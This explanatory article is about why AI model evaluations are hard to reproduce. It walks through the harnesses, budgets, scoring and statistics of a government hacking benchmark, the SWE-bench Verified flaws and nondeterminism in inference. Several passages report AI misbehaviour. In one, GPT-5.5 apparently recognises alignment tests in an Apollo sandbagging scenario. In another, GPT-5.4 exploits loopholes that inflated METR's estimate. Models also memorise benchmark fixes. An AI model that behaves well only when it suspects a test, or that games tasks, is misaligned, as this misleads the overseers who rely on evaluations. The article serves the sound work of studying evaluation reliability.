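# Reproducibility of AI Model Evaluations

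## What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is a test, with a stated scoring method, of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to judge risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and researchers run them to compare models. An evaluation is reproducible if a different team gets the same result with the original data, code and conditions. Readers who cannot rerun a test have to trust the tester, and regulators have begun to ask for evidence of reproducibility. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. A result is internally valid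 if it is true within the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test.

Reproducing an AI evaluation is difficult because the score depends on both the model and the set-up, and reports often omit much of the set-up.

### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of AI evaluation is a question-and-answer benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers apply to many models. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model answers each question, and a program checks the answer against a key. Repeating the test requires the questions, the wording of the prompt, the model and a few settings.

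In an agent test, the model works through a task over many steps, running commands, reading the output and choosing its next action. It does this through software called a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that performance in these tests depends on the harness and the environment as well as on the model.

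Some of these environments are large. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used it to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once.

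Evaluations also differ in purpose. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A behaviour evaluation measures what it tends to do, such as whether it lies or takes actions that nobody assigned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to a blocked release or to training that removes the skill, and checked whether it would fail deliberately. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but this good behaviour is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in 52% of those runs, Apollo found clear signs in the model's written reasoning that it took the situation for an alignment test, compared with 0% in comparison runs.

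A test of safeguards measures how well refusals, filters and monitors hold up against someone who wants to misuse a model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports several such tests of another Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests in a set of 30 openly malicious hacking questions but never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits without an openly malicious purpose, so either set alone would have given a misleading picture of its safeguards.

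Mixing up these purposes can make a score meaningless. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a set of hacking exercises on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and recorded a success rate of 0%, because the model refused in all 117 runs before using a tool. The score is useless as a measure of capability, as the researchers point out, but it is quite informative about Fable 5's safeguards.

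Some tests need people as well as software. In red teaming, experts probe a model by hand, and in uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of the institute's first year, reports that its red teams usually tried each scenario only once, so the findings usually had not been repeated, even by the same team.

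### Who runs evaluations, and what rests on them

Developers test their own models and usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a release. They sometimes give few details about how they got those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models released some two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested the same model on a suite that it had fixed in advance and that included non-public tasks, and found its performance close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of figures may be accurate, since they come from different tests.

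Governments run evaluations through institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cyber, biological and chemical risks among those it tests for.

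Evaluators outside government include non-profits such as METR, which tests AI agents, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology. Commercial firms also evaluate models; Anthropic has brought in evaluators from the consultancy Accenture, with access similar to that of employees. Academics build many of the benchmarks that other evaluators use, and publish results in papers and on leaderboards. The public leaderboard for Cybench, a security benchmark from Stanford University, shows the share of tasks each model solves and the hardest task it has solved.

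Outside evaluators often have little time to do their work. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its work. A standard adopted by several evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and which requests it should decline from the general public. According to NIST, US agencies are starting to use evaluation in procurement under an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration. In 2024, UK AISI thought the science of evaluation was too new for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and the evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 were not much more confident.

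### One evaluation from start to finish

In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 ± 2.9 on the CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark. To reproduce this score, a second team would have to repeat CAISI's procedure.

An evaluation starts with a claim. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of other models and concluded that it was probably the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) in this field at its release, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI separates comparisons like this from claims about the most a model can do, because a comparison requires the same budget and scoring for every model, while a claim about the maximum requires the strongest set-up each model can get. An outsider has to know which kind of claim the tester was making before deciding which details to hold fixed.

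The tasks were 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system and retrieves a secret string, the flag. CAISI took them from a platform at Arizona State University, apparently the one behind pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, an open collection of past competition challenges.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical task, MOTP. The agent is told to capture the flag on a server at a given address and receives copies of the server's files. One file reveals that the username and password are both "admin". Another checks the one-time passcode so loosely that it can accept a plain true/false value as the right code. The agent's copies contain only a dummy flag, so the agent has to carry out the attack to get the real one from the server.

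To run the same tasks, an outsider needs the exact task list, the files, the server software and the rules on internet access. Internet access matters because solutions to old competitions may be online. The task list can change while the benchmark keeps its name. Inspect Evals, which provides a public, ready-to-run version of *Cybench*, removed the task MOTP in March 2026 because of its software licence, leaving 39 of the original 40 tasks.

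The next component is the model, and its name alone does not specify what was tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's API, the interface through which outsiders send inputs to a model on the provider's computers. CAISI warns that tests through an API may give different results. It chose the FP8 version, which stores parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. For temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), context length, system prompt and thinking effort, CAISI followed the developer's recommendations but did not report the values. To check its installation, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks. A second team would need the same weights, number format and serving software, and the values of the settings that CAISI did not report.

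The public cannot do this for the American models in the same table, because CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with system-level safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers cannot get those versions. An outsider could in principle check GLM-5.2's result of 39.3 but not GPT-5.5's 70.5, and so could not verify the comparison between them.

As its harness CAISI used the ReAct agent built into Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and action. Zhang and colleagues write the similar loop of their own agent as three operations:

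- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). From its memory m the agent produces a response r, which includes an action a, such as a command.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The command changes the state s of the environment and returns an observation o.
- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The response and the observation go into memory for the next step.

The update step alone can be implemented in many ways. Zhang and colleagues' agent kept its first prompt and the last three responses and observations. Kassianik and colleagues had the harness compress the history whenever it filled 90% of the model's context window. To reproduce the evaluation, an outsider therefore needs the exact version of the harness code, with its prompts and list of tools.

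The budget was one million weighted tokens, presumably per challenge, though CAISI does not say. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and takes in 500,000 unique ones, but rereads its growing history at every step, so its input totals 20 million tokens. Its weighted use is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000, which is within budget. A team that read "one million tokens" as a plain count would have stopped the same agent very early.

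Other testers set the budget in different units. Kassianik and colleagues cap spending at $2.10 a run. In one pair of studies, UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Sometimes the limit is a default in the code. A 2025 edition of Inspect Evals ended a Cybench challenge after 30 messages unless the user changed the setting. The budget also includes the number of attempts. Kassianik and colleagues run every challenge three times and allow three submissions per run, while CAISI does not state the number of attempts for its 285 challenges.

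Elicitation means getting a model to produce its best performance or the behaviour of interest. CAISI mentions no special prompt for the hacking tasks, but for its mathematics benchmarks it used one supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. To reproduce an evaluation, an outsider needs the final prompts and settings, and preferably a record of what the testers tried and dropped. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep such a record.

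Scoring rules vary, even though the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. Kassianik and colleagues accept any submission that contains the flag, regardless of capitalization. Zhang and colleagues also give the point if the flag appears in a command's output, even if the agent never submits it. CAISI reports the percentage of challenges completed but doesn't state its matching rule. A second language model often grades open-ended answers, in which case an outsider would also need that model's version and instructions to reproduce the scores.

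The next step is analysis, which starts from the transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and score. Reading transcripts can change the result. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a loophole. Reproducing the second figure requires knowing which runs METR excluded and why. CAISI does not describe a transcript review for its hacking benchmark.

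CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam statistics, to get from separate scores to "about level with Opus 4.6". Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 400 more points of ability means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI also used the method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32 on this benchmark from a subset of the tasks. To redo this part of the analysis, a second team would need task-level results for the other models in the fit.

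The last part of an evaluation is the reported score. A score of 39.3% on 285 challenges means the model passed 112 of them. The ± 2.9 is a standard error, and it matches the formula for 285 pass-or-fail results, √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 0.029. The same calculation fits the other three models with full results, so CAISI probably recorded a single pass or fail per challenge. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 34% to 45%.

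That range does not include variation from changing the harness, budget or serving software. On ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 in its report of 8 July. The joint page by UK AISI and CAISI, first released on 23 July, lists the same model at 24%, with no explanation of the difference.

| Part | CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | What a second team needs |
|---|---|---|
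| Claim | Comparison with other models | The claim, in words |
| Tasks | 285 capture-the-flag challenges | Task list, files, servers, network rules |
| Model | Downloaded weights, FP8 | Exact weights, serving software, setting values, safeguards on or off |
| Harness | Inspect's ReAct agent | Code version, prompts, tools, memory rule |
| Budget | 1 million weighted tokens | Unit, limit, number of attempts |
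| Elicitation | Developer's recommended settings | Final prompts, record of what was tried |
| Scoring | Share of challenges completed | Matching rule or grader |
| Analysis | Item response theory across benchmarks | Transcripts, excluded runs, task-level results |
| Reported number | 39.3 ± 2.9 | What the ± covers |

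## What counts as reproducing a result

If a second team obtained everything in that table, tested GLM-5.2 again and got 36% instead of 39.3%, it could reasonably claim to have reproduced CAISI's result. If it used its own hacking tasks, the two scores would not be comparable, but the team could still check CAISI's broader claim that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers have used "reproduce" for both kinds of check, although the two catch different mistakes.

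### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A team repeats its own evaluation by running it again with the same set-up. A different team reproduces the evaluation by running it with the original data, code and conditions, or replicates it by testing the same claim with its own implementation or tasks.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computer science research, draws similar lines when it awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproducing a result as a different team getting the same measurement, to a stated precision, with the authors' own software, data and scripts. To replicate the result, the team must develop all of these independently. By that standard, a team that writes its own harness but uses the original tasks has only partly replicated an AI evaluation.

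ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduce" and "replicate" in 2020 to match other sciences, so older papers may use the terms the other way round. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the two by whether a study collects new data, rather than by whether a new team does the work. A laboratory that collects new data to check its own finding is therefore replicating it.

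| What happens | ACM before 2020 | ACM since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, same set-up | Repeatability | Repeatability | Replication, if the data are new |
| Different team, original materials | Replicability | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Different team, own materials | Reproducibility | Replicability | Replicability |

Repeating an evaluation shows how much the score varies by chance, and it can expose unreliable servers or tools. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* states that any well-controlled experiment should be repeatable. But repeating cannot expose a mistake in the set-up. A grader that wrongly rejects answers written as fractions will reject them on every run. Repeating also hides gaps in the documentation, because the original team already knows the settings it forgot to write down.

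A different team has only the documentation to work from, so it soon notices what is missing. It can also find errors in the calculations. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recall a 2010 economics paper that linked external debt of 60% of GDP to slower growth and that, by some accounts, governments used to justify austerity. Researchers who tried to redo the analysis found missing data and errors in the original calculations. When they analysed the data correctly, they found no common trend among the OECD countries. Redoing an analysis can reveal errors like these without a new study, but a flaw in the shared materials is harder to catch. If the answer key is wrong, both teams will mark the same correct answers as mistakes.

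Replication can catch such flaws because the second team uses different materials. It also shows whether a finding holds outside the original test. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the new studies gave a significant result in the same direction, and the effects were about half as large as in the originals.

A failed replication is hard to interpret. If GLM-5.2 fell well behind Opus 4.6 on a second team's hacking tasks, CAISI might have made a mistake, the new tasks might need different skills, or the new harness might suit GLM-5.2 badly. The National Academies point out that some failures to replicate help science by revealing unknown effects, and that only further investigation can distinguish these from errors. A successful replication can also mislead if both evaluations share a flaw, such as using tasks from websites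 that the model saw in training.

All three checks require deciding how close two results have to be. The National Academies expect almost bit-for-bit agreement in many cases when someone recomputes a result from the original data and code. An AI evaluation can meet that standard if the second team only rescores the saved transcripts with the original program. If the team runs the model again, the model will usually write different answers, and the score will shift a little.

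ACM asks only for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and says that any differences should not change a paper's main claims. In the GLM-5.2 example, each score has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the difference between them has one of about √2 × 2.9 ≈ 4.1 points, and a gap of 3.3 could easily be chance. (The true allowance is somewhat smaller. The 2.9 includes the luck of which tasks are in the set, and both teams used the same tasks.)

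Two scores can be close and still disagree, as the National Academies explain. The gap between scores of 60.0% and 61.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. For scores of 60% and 66%, each with a standard error of 4 points, the gap is about equal to the standard error of the difference. The second pair is much more likely to come from the same underlying performance, even though its gap is larger.

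### The Code of Practice's definition

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit in Appendix 3.1 to run their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the Commission, the chapter containing this rule is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The rule covers the evaluations in their full risk assessments, such as the one before a release, but not the lighter checks they run at other times.

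The Code's glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on those results. This definition is very close to the National Academies'. It also makes clear that rerunning a model counts as reproduction, because the input data are the same even though the new answers are arguably new data.

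The glossary then gives three kinds of evidence for reproducibility:

- successful peer review or reproduction by independent third parties
- secure release of evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models
- use of public APIs, technical standards and tools

None of these is compulsory. The glossary introduces them with "may be shown by, e.g." and joins them with "and/or", so a company can choose one of them or offer something else, but it must still ensure reproducibility.

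The options differ greatly in strength. The National Academies distinguish between two questions: whether the data and analysis are clear enough for someone to check, and whether they support the result when checked. A third party that reproduces a result settles the second question. A release to the AI Office settles only the first, until the Office or someone else reruns the evaluation. Using a public API may settle neither, because a company could test its model through the same API as its customers, with a standard tool, and still keep its prompts secret.

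The definition does not cover replication, so a company can satisfy it without any evidence that a different set of tasks would lead to the same conclusion. Other parts of the Code partly fill this gap. Its examples of evidence for internal validity include rerunning evaluations in different environments and with different prompts, although the company may do all of this itself. The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, who may bring their own tests.

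A company need not bring in outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. To qualify for this exemption, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the earlier one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If another team ran those benchmarks and got a higher score for the new model, the case for skipping outside evaluation would be much weaker.

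### Validity and portability

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) named the Code's three requirements as aims, along with a fourth, portability, in an earlier proposal for an EU taskforce, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*.

On internal validity, Paskov and colleagues cite studies in which rewording benchmark questions changed the scores substantially, so the scores partly reflected the wording and not just the model's ability. Reproducing the result would not reveal this problem, because the second team would use the same wording.

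A reproducible result can also lack external validity. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content, but Paskov and colleagues point out that the test did not account for users who remove the model's safeguards through fine-tuning (extra training), which is cheap. Another team could reproduce Meta's figures exactly without learning anything more about that risk.

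Portability is how easily different organizations can run an evaluation on their own computers. A test that takes months to install may be reproducible in principle, but few people will try. A test that depends on live websites may give different results every week, even if it installs in five minutes. The Code does not list portability as a requirement, but the public tools it accepts as evidence of reproducibility also help with it.

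Paskov and colleagues also accept that reproducibility may not suit every kind of evaluation, and they ask evaluators to justify its absence. Appendix 3.1 of the Code has no such exception, so its definition is awkward to apply to some of the evaluations below.

### A flawed benchmark that reproduces perfectly

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It gets credit only if the change passes every hidden test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the reviewers removed those that seemed unfair.

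The annotators who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

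In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details that the task descriptions didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation` that isn't in the task description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

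In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. One task comes from a change that fixed three problems in sympy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

A second team would get the same failures from the same solutions, so reproduction would only confirm the wrong score. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

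Some models did better on the flawed tasks than they should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced the parameter. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for at least some tasks. Scores were therefore lowered by unfair tests and raised by contamination, and a rerun would repeat both errors.

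OpenAI used o3's 64 repeated runs to choose which tasks to audit, but people had to read the tasks to find out what was wrong with them. Epoch AI did its own review and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI's audit is itself hard to reproduce, because its post explains two of the flawed tasks in detail but does not list the other 80. Outsiders can check its reasoning but not the 59.4% figure.

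### A trial that nobody can run again

For some evaluations, exact reproduction is impossible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, trained them in safety and in using AI models, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble a method for building viruses from genetic material.

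Another team could not recreate these conditions. The participants are no longer beginners. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, and developers eventually withdraw old models. Ordinary customers cannot get the versions without classifiers. The participants could also switch between models or use several at once, so the treatment depended partly on their own choices. Laboratory work also involves many small decisions that papers may leave out. The National Academies give the examples of what size of flask researchers used and whether they shook or stirred it.

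Another team could still reproduce the analysis. For studies with human subjects, ACM suggests that outsiders might carefully inspect the protocol and independently analyse the collected data. ACM called this "replication" under its old terminology, but it fits the current meaning of reproduction. Such a check could uncover a calculation error or a biased way of judging success, but it would not show whether another 153 people would have performed similarly.

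A new trial could show that, but it would have to be large. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and about half of each completed a given task. The standard error of the difference between them would be √(2 × 0.25 / 76.5), or about 8 percentage points. Two perfectly run trials of this size could easily differ by 10 points in their estimates of how much AI helps. If the second trial used 2026 models, a larger effect might come from better models, different participants or chance. That trial would also measure something different, since Hong and colleagues measured the help people got from mid-2025 models.

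Read strictly, the Code's definition would exclude this trial, because nobody can obtain its results again under the same conditions. Excluding it would be a mistake, since random assignment and a comparison group make it better evidence about real-world help than many benchmarks that anyone can rerun. Paskov and colleagues' rule suits the trial better. Under that rule, evaluators should explain why reproduction is impossible and share whatever outsiders can still check.

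### A model that recognizes the test

In Apollo Research's test, GPT-5.5 did not underperform, although the scenario gave it a reason to. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. With scores that high, another team running the same tests would very probably get almost the same result.

The scores have at least two explanations. GPT-5.5 may answer honestly whatever the consequences, or it may answer honestly when it suspects a test. The second is a serious possibility because, in 52% of the runs, Apollo found signs that the model suspected an alignment test.

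More runs of the same test cannot separate these explanations. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor:

new odds = old odds × P(result | honest always) / P(result | honest when tested)

If the model recognizes the test, both hypotheses predict correct answers, so each successful reproduction multiplies the odds by about 1, and even twenty would barely change them. A replication would be more useful if the new scenario looked less like a test, because the hypotheses would then predict different behaviour.

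Apollo's result is still some evidence that GPT-5.5's good behaviour did not depend on recognizing the test. The model got nearly every answer right, so it must also have done so in most of the 48% of runs where Apollo did not find signs of this recognition. The evidence would be stronger if the written reasoning always showed what the model had recognized, but nobody can be sure that it does.

A second team also needs access to that reasoning. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had this access in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. A team that saw only the answers could reproduce the scores of 100% and 99.6% without discovering the 52% figure, which is the main reason to treat those scores with caution.

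### Whether evidence has to be reproducible

A result can be evidence before anyone has reproduced it, and sometimes even if nobody can. The public cannot check CAISI's score for a version of GPT-5.5 without safeguards, but the score is still evidence for readers who trust CAISI to run its tests properly. Strict reproducibility is therefore not necessary, but people outside the original team need some way to find mistakes, whether by rerunning the test, rescoring the transcripts or reanalysing the data. Otherwise, readers have only the tester's reputation to rely on.

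Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that policymakers should demand higher standards of reproducibility from AI research, because weak studies make it hard to tell which risks deserve priority. This makes sense for automated benchmarks, which other teams can rerun fairly cheaply. Applying stricter standards to all evidence, however, would favour multiple-choice questions over human trials simply because the questions are easier to rerun, and regulators would lose some of their best information about what people can do with AI.

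Reproducibility does not guarantee accuracy. The National Academies compare measurement to archery, where arrows can land close together but far from the bull's-eye. An archer can see the target, but nobody knows a model's true programming ability or how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested, so evaluators cannot tell from consistent scores whether they are measuring the right thing.

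## Why the same evaluation gives different scores

Two teams can give the same model the same questions and still report different scores. Chance in the model's answers explains some of the difference, and the computers that run the model add to it. Small choices in prompting, grading and analysis can matter even more. A second team needs to know how much variation to expect from all this before it can tell whether its own score confirms the original one. (Teams may also change the harness or the budget on purpose, which is a separate matter.)

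### Chance in the model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on question i into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. For a benchmark of n questions, the variance of the overall score is

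Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and σᵢ² is the variance of the random part of the score on question i. If a second team uses the same questions, only this randomness makes its score differ from the first team's.

Luck in a model's answers can add a lot of variance to its score. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of that chance is then 1/12, and the average variance from luck is 1/6, twice as much. On a benchmark of 500 such questions, luck would give each run a standard deviation of √(1/6 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points, and two runs of one model would often differ by 2 or 3 points. The paper introducing the statistics library *evalci* (2026) points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

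The usual remedy is to ask each question several times and average the results. In Miller's case, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can cut it by two-thirds at most, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, evaluators can remove the randomness in the answers entirely by using the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score, if they have access to it.

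Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can change the score itself, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, a model that used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time will always get it right, and one that got it right 40% of the time never will. If the chances of success across questions range evenly from one-third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. A team that lowers the temperature may therefore fail to reproduce a sound result.

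### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to how servers group requests.

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of terms for every token it writes.

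To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. With a small batch, some of the chip's processing cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. With a large batch, it may compute each sum on a single core. The numbers in the same request can therefore be added in a different order depending on how many other people are using the service.

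The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But sometimes the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities, and a tiny difference changes which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards is then based on a different text.

Thinking Machines shows that users see random variation in a language model's output because the server processes each request in a batch with others, which the user can't control or observe. Given exactly the same batch, the server normally produces exactly the same output. The common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

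To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

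This consistency makes the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two consistent versions, though the researchers had done little to optimize it. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can choose to accept the delay, but a team that uses a company's API can't control how the company's servers run the model.

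The experiment used a single prompt and measured differences in wording, which don't necessarily affect a score. For instance, the outputs gave two different birthplaces, but both are correct. Batch effects probably matter more in long tasks, where one different token can lead to a different command and then to a different situation.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, and ran every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests such as refunds and changes to airline bookings. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran on the provider's defaults, and the differences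 between their runs reflect both sampling and server effects.

For each task, the researchers calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails gets 1. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give only 0.04. Average consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

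An agent can be inconsistent on single tasks and still get a stable overall score, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The more tasks there are, the more stable the score. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance on every task, which is close to the 50% at which scores vary most. On GAIA's 165 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 165), or 3.8 points. On the 26 τ-bench tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, it would be 9.6 points. With so few tasks, one team could easily get 60% and another 50% without either making a mistake.

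A single run cannot distinguish this agent from one that always solves the same 60% of tasks. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same researchers explain that the difference matters to users because they can work around failures on known tasks but not unpredictable failures. It also matters to a second team repeating the evaluation, because the predictable agent should get almost the same score every time. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report how much each task's result varied between runs.

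The environment can also change between runs. Websites disappear, tool makers rename parameters and databases move. Rabanser and colleagues imitated some of these changes by reordering fields, renaming parameters and using different date formats. In a separate test, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well in both tests, but rewording the instructions hurt some models' performance more.

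These results suggest that a second team need not worry much about a renamed field, but they don't cover changes in content. A GAIA task may become impossible if the only page with the answer goes offline, and it becomes trivial if someone posts the solution. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning benchmarks over time to detect such drift. Using a saved copy of the pages would prevent it, but would make the test less like real use of the web.

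### Prompt format and answer extraction

Small differences in the prompt had large effects on older models' scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) compared two common ways of asking the multiple-choice science questions in the ARC benchmark. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the other format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters.

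On ARC, Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the cloze format and 81.3% with the lettered format, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what random guessing would achieve. Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 10 points in the cloze format and 46 in the lettered format, so the size of its lead depended largely on the prompt. Biderman and colleagues think the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used the lettered format for their published ARC scores, but they could not find this documented in the technical reports.

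Evaluations that use the same benchmark can still use different prompts. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison in which three software versions of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, produced very different scores and ranked the models differently. Scores also differ because some people average over all MMLU questions, while others first average within each subject. This choice alone changes the result by several percentage points.

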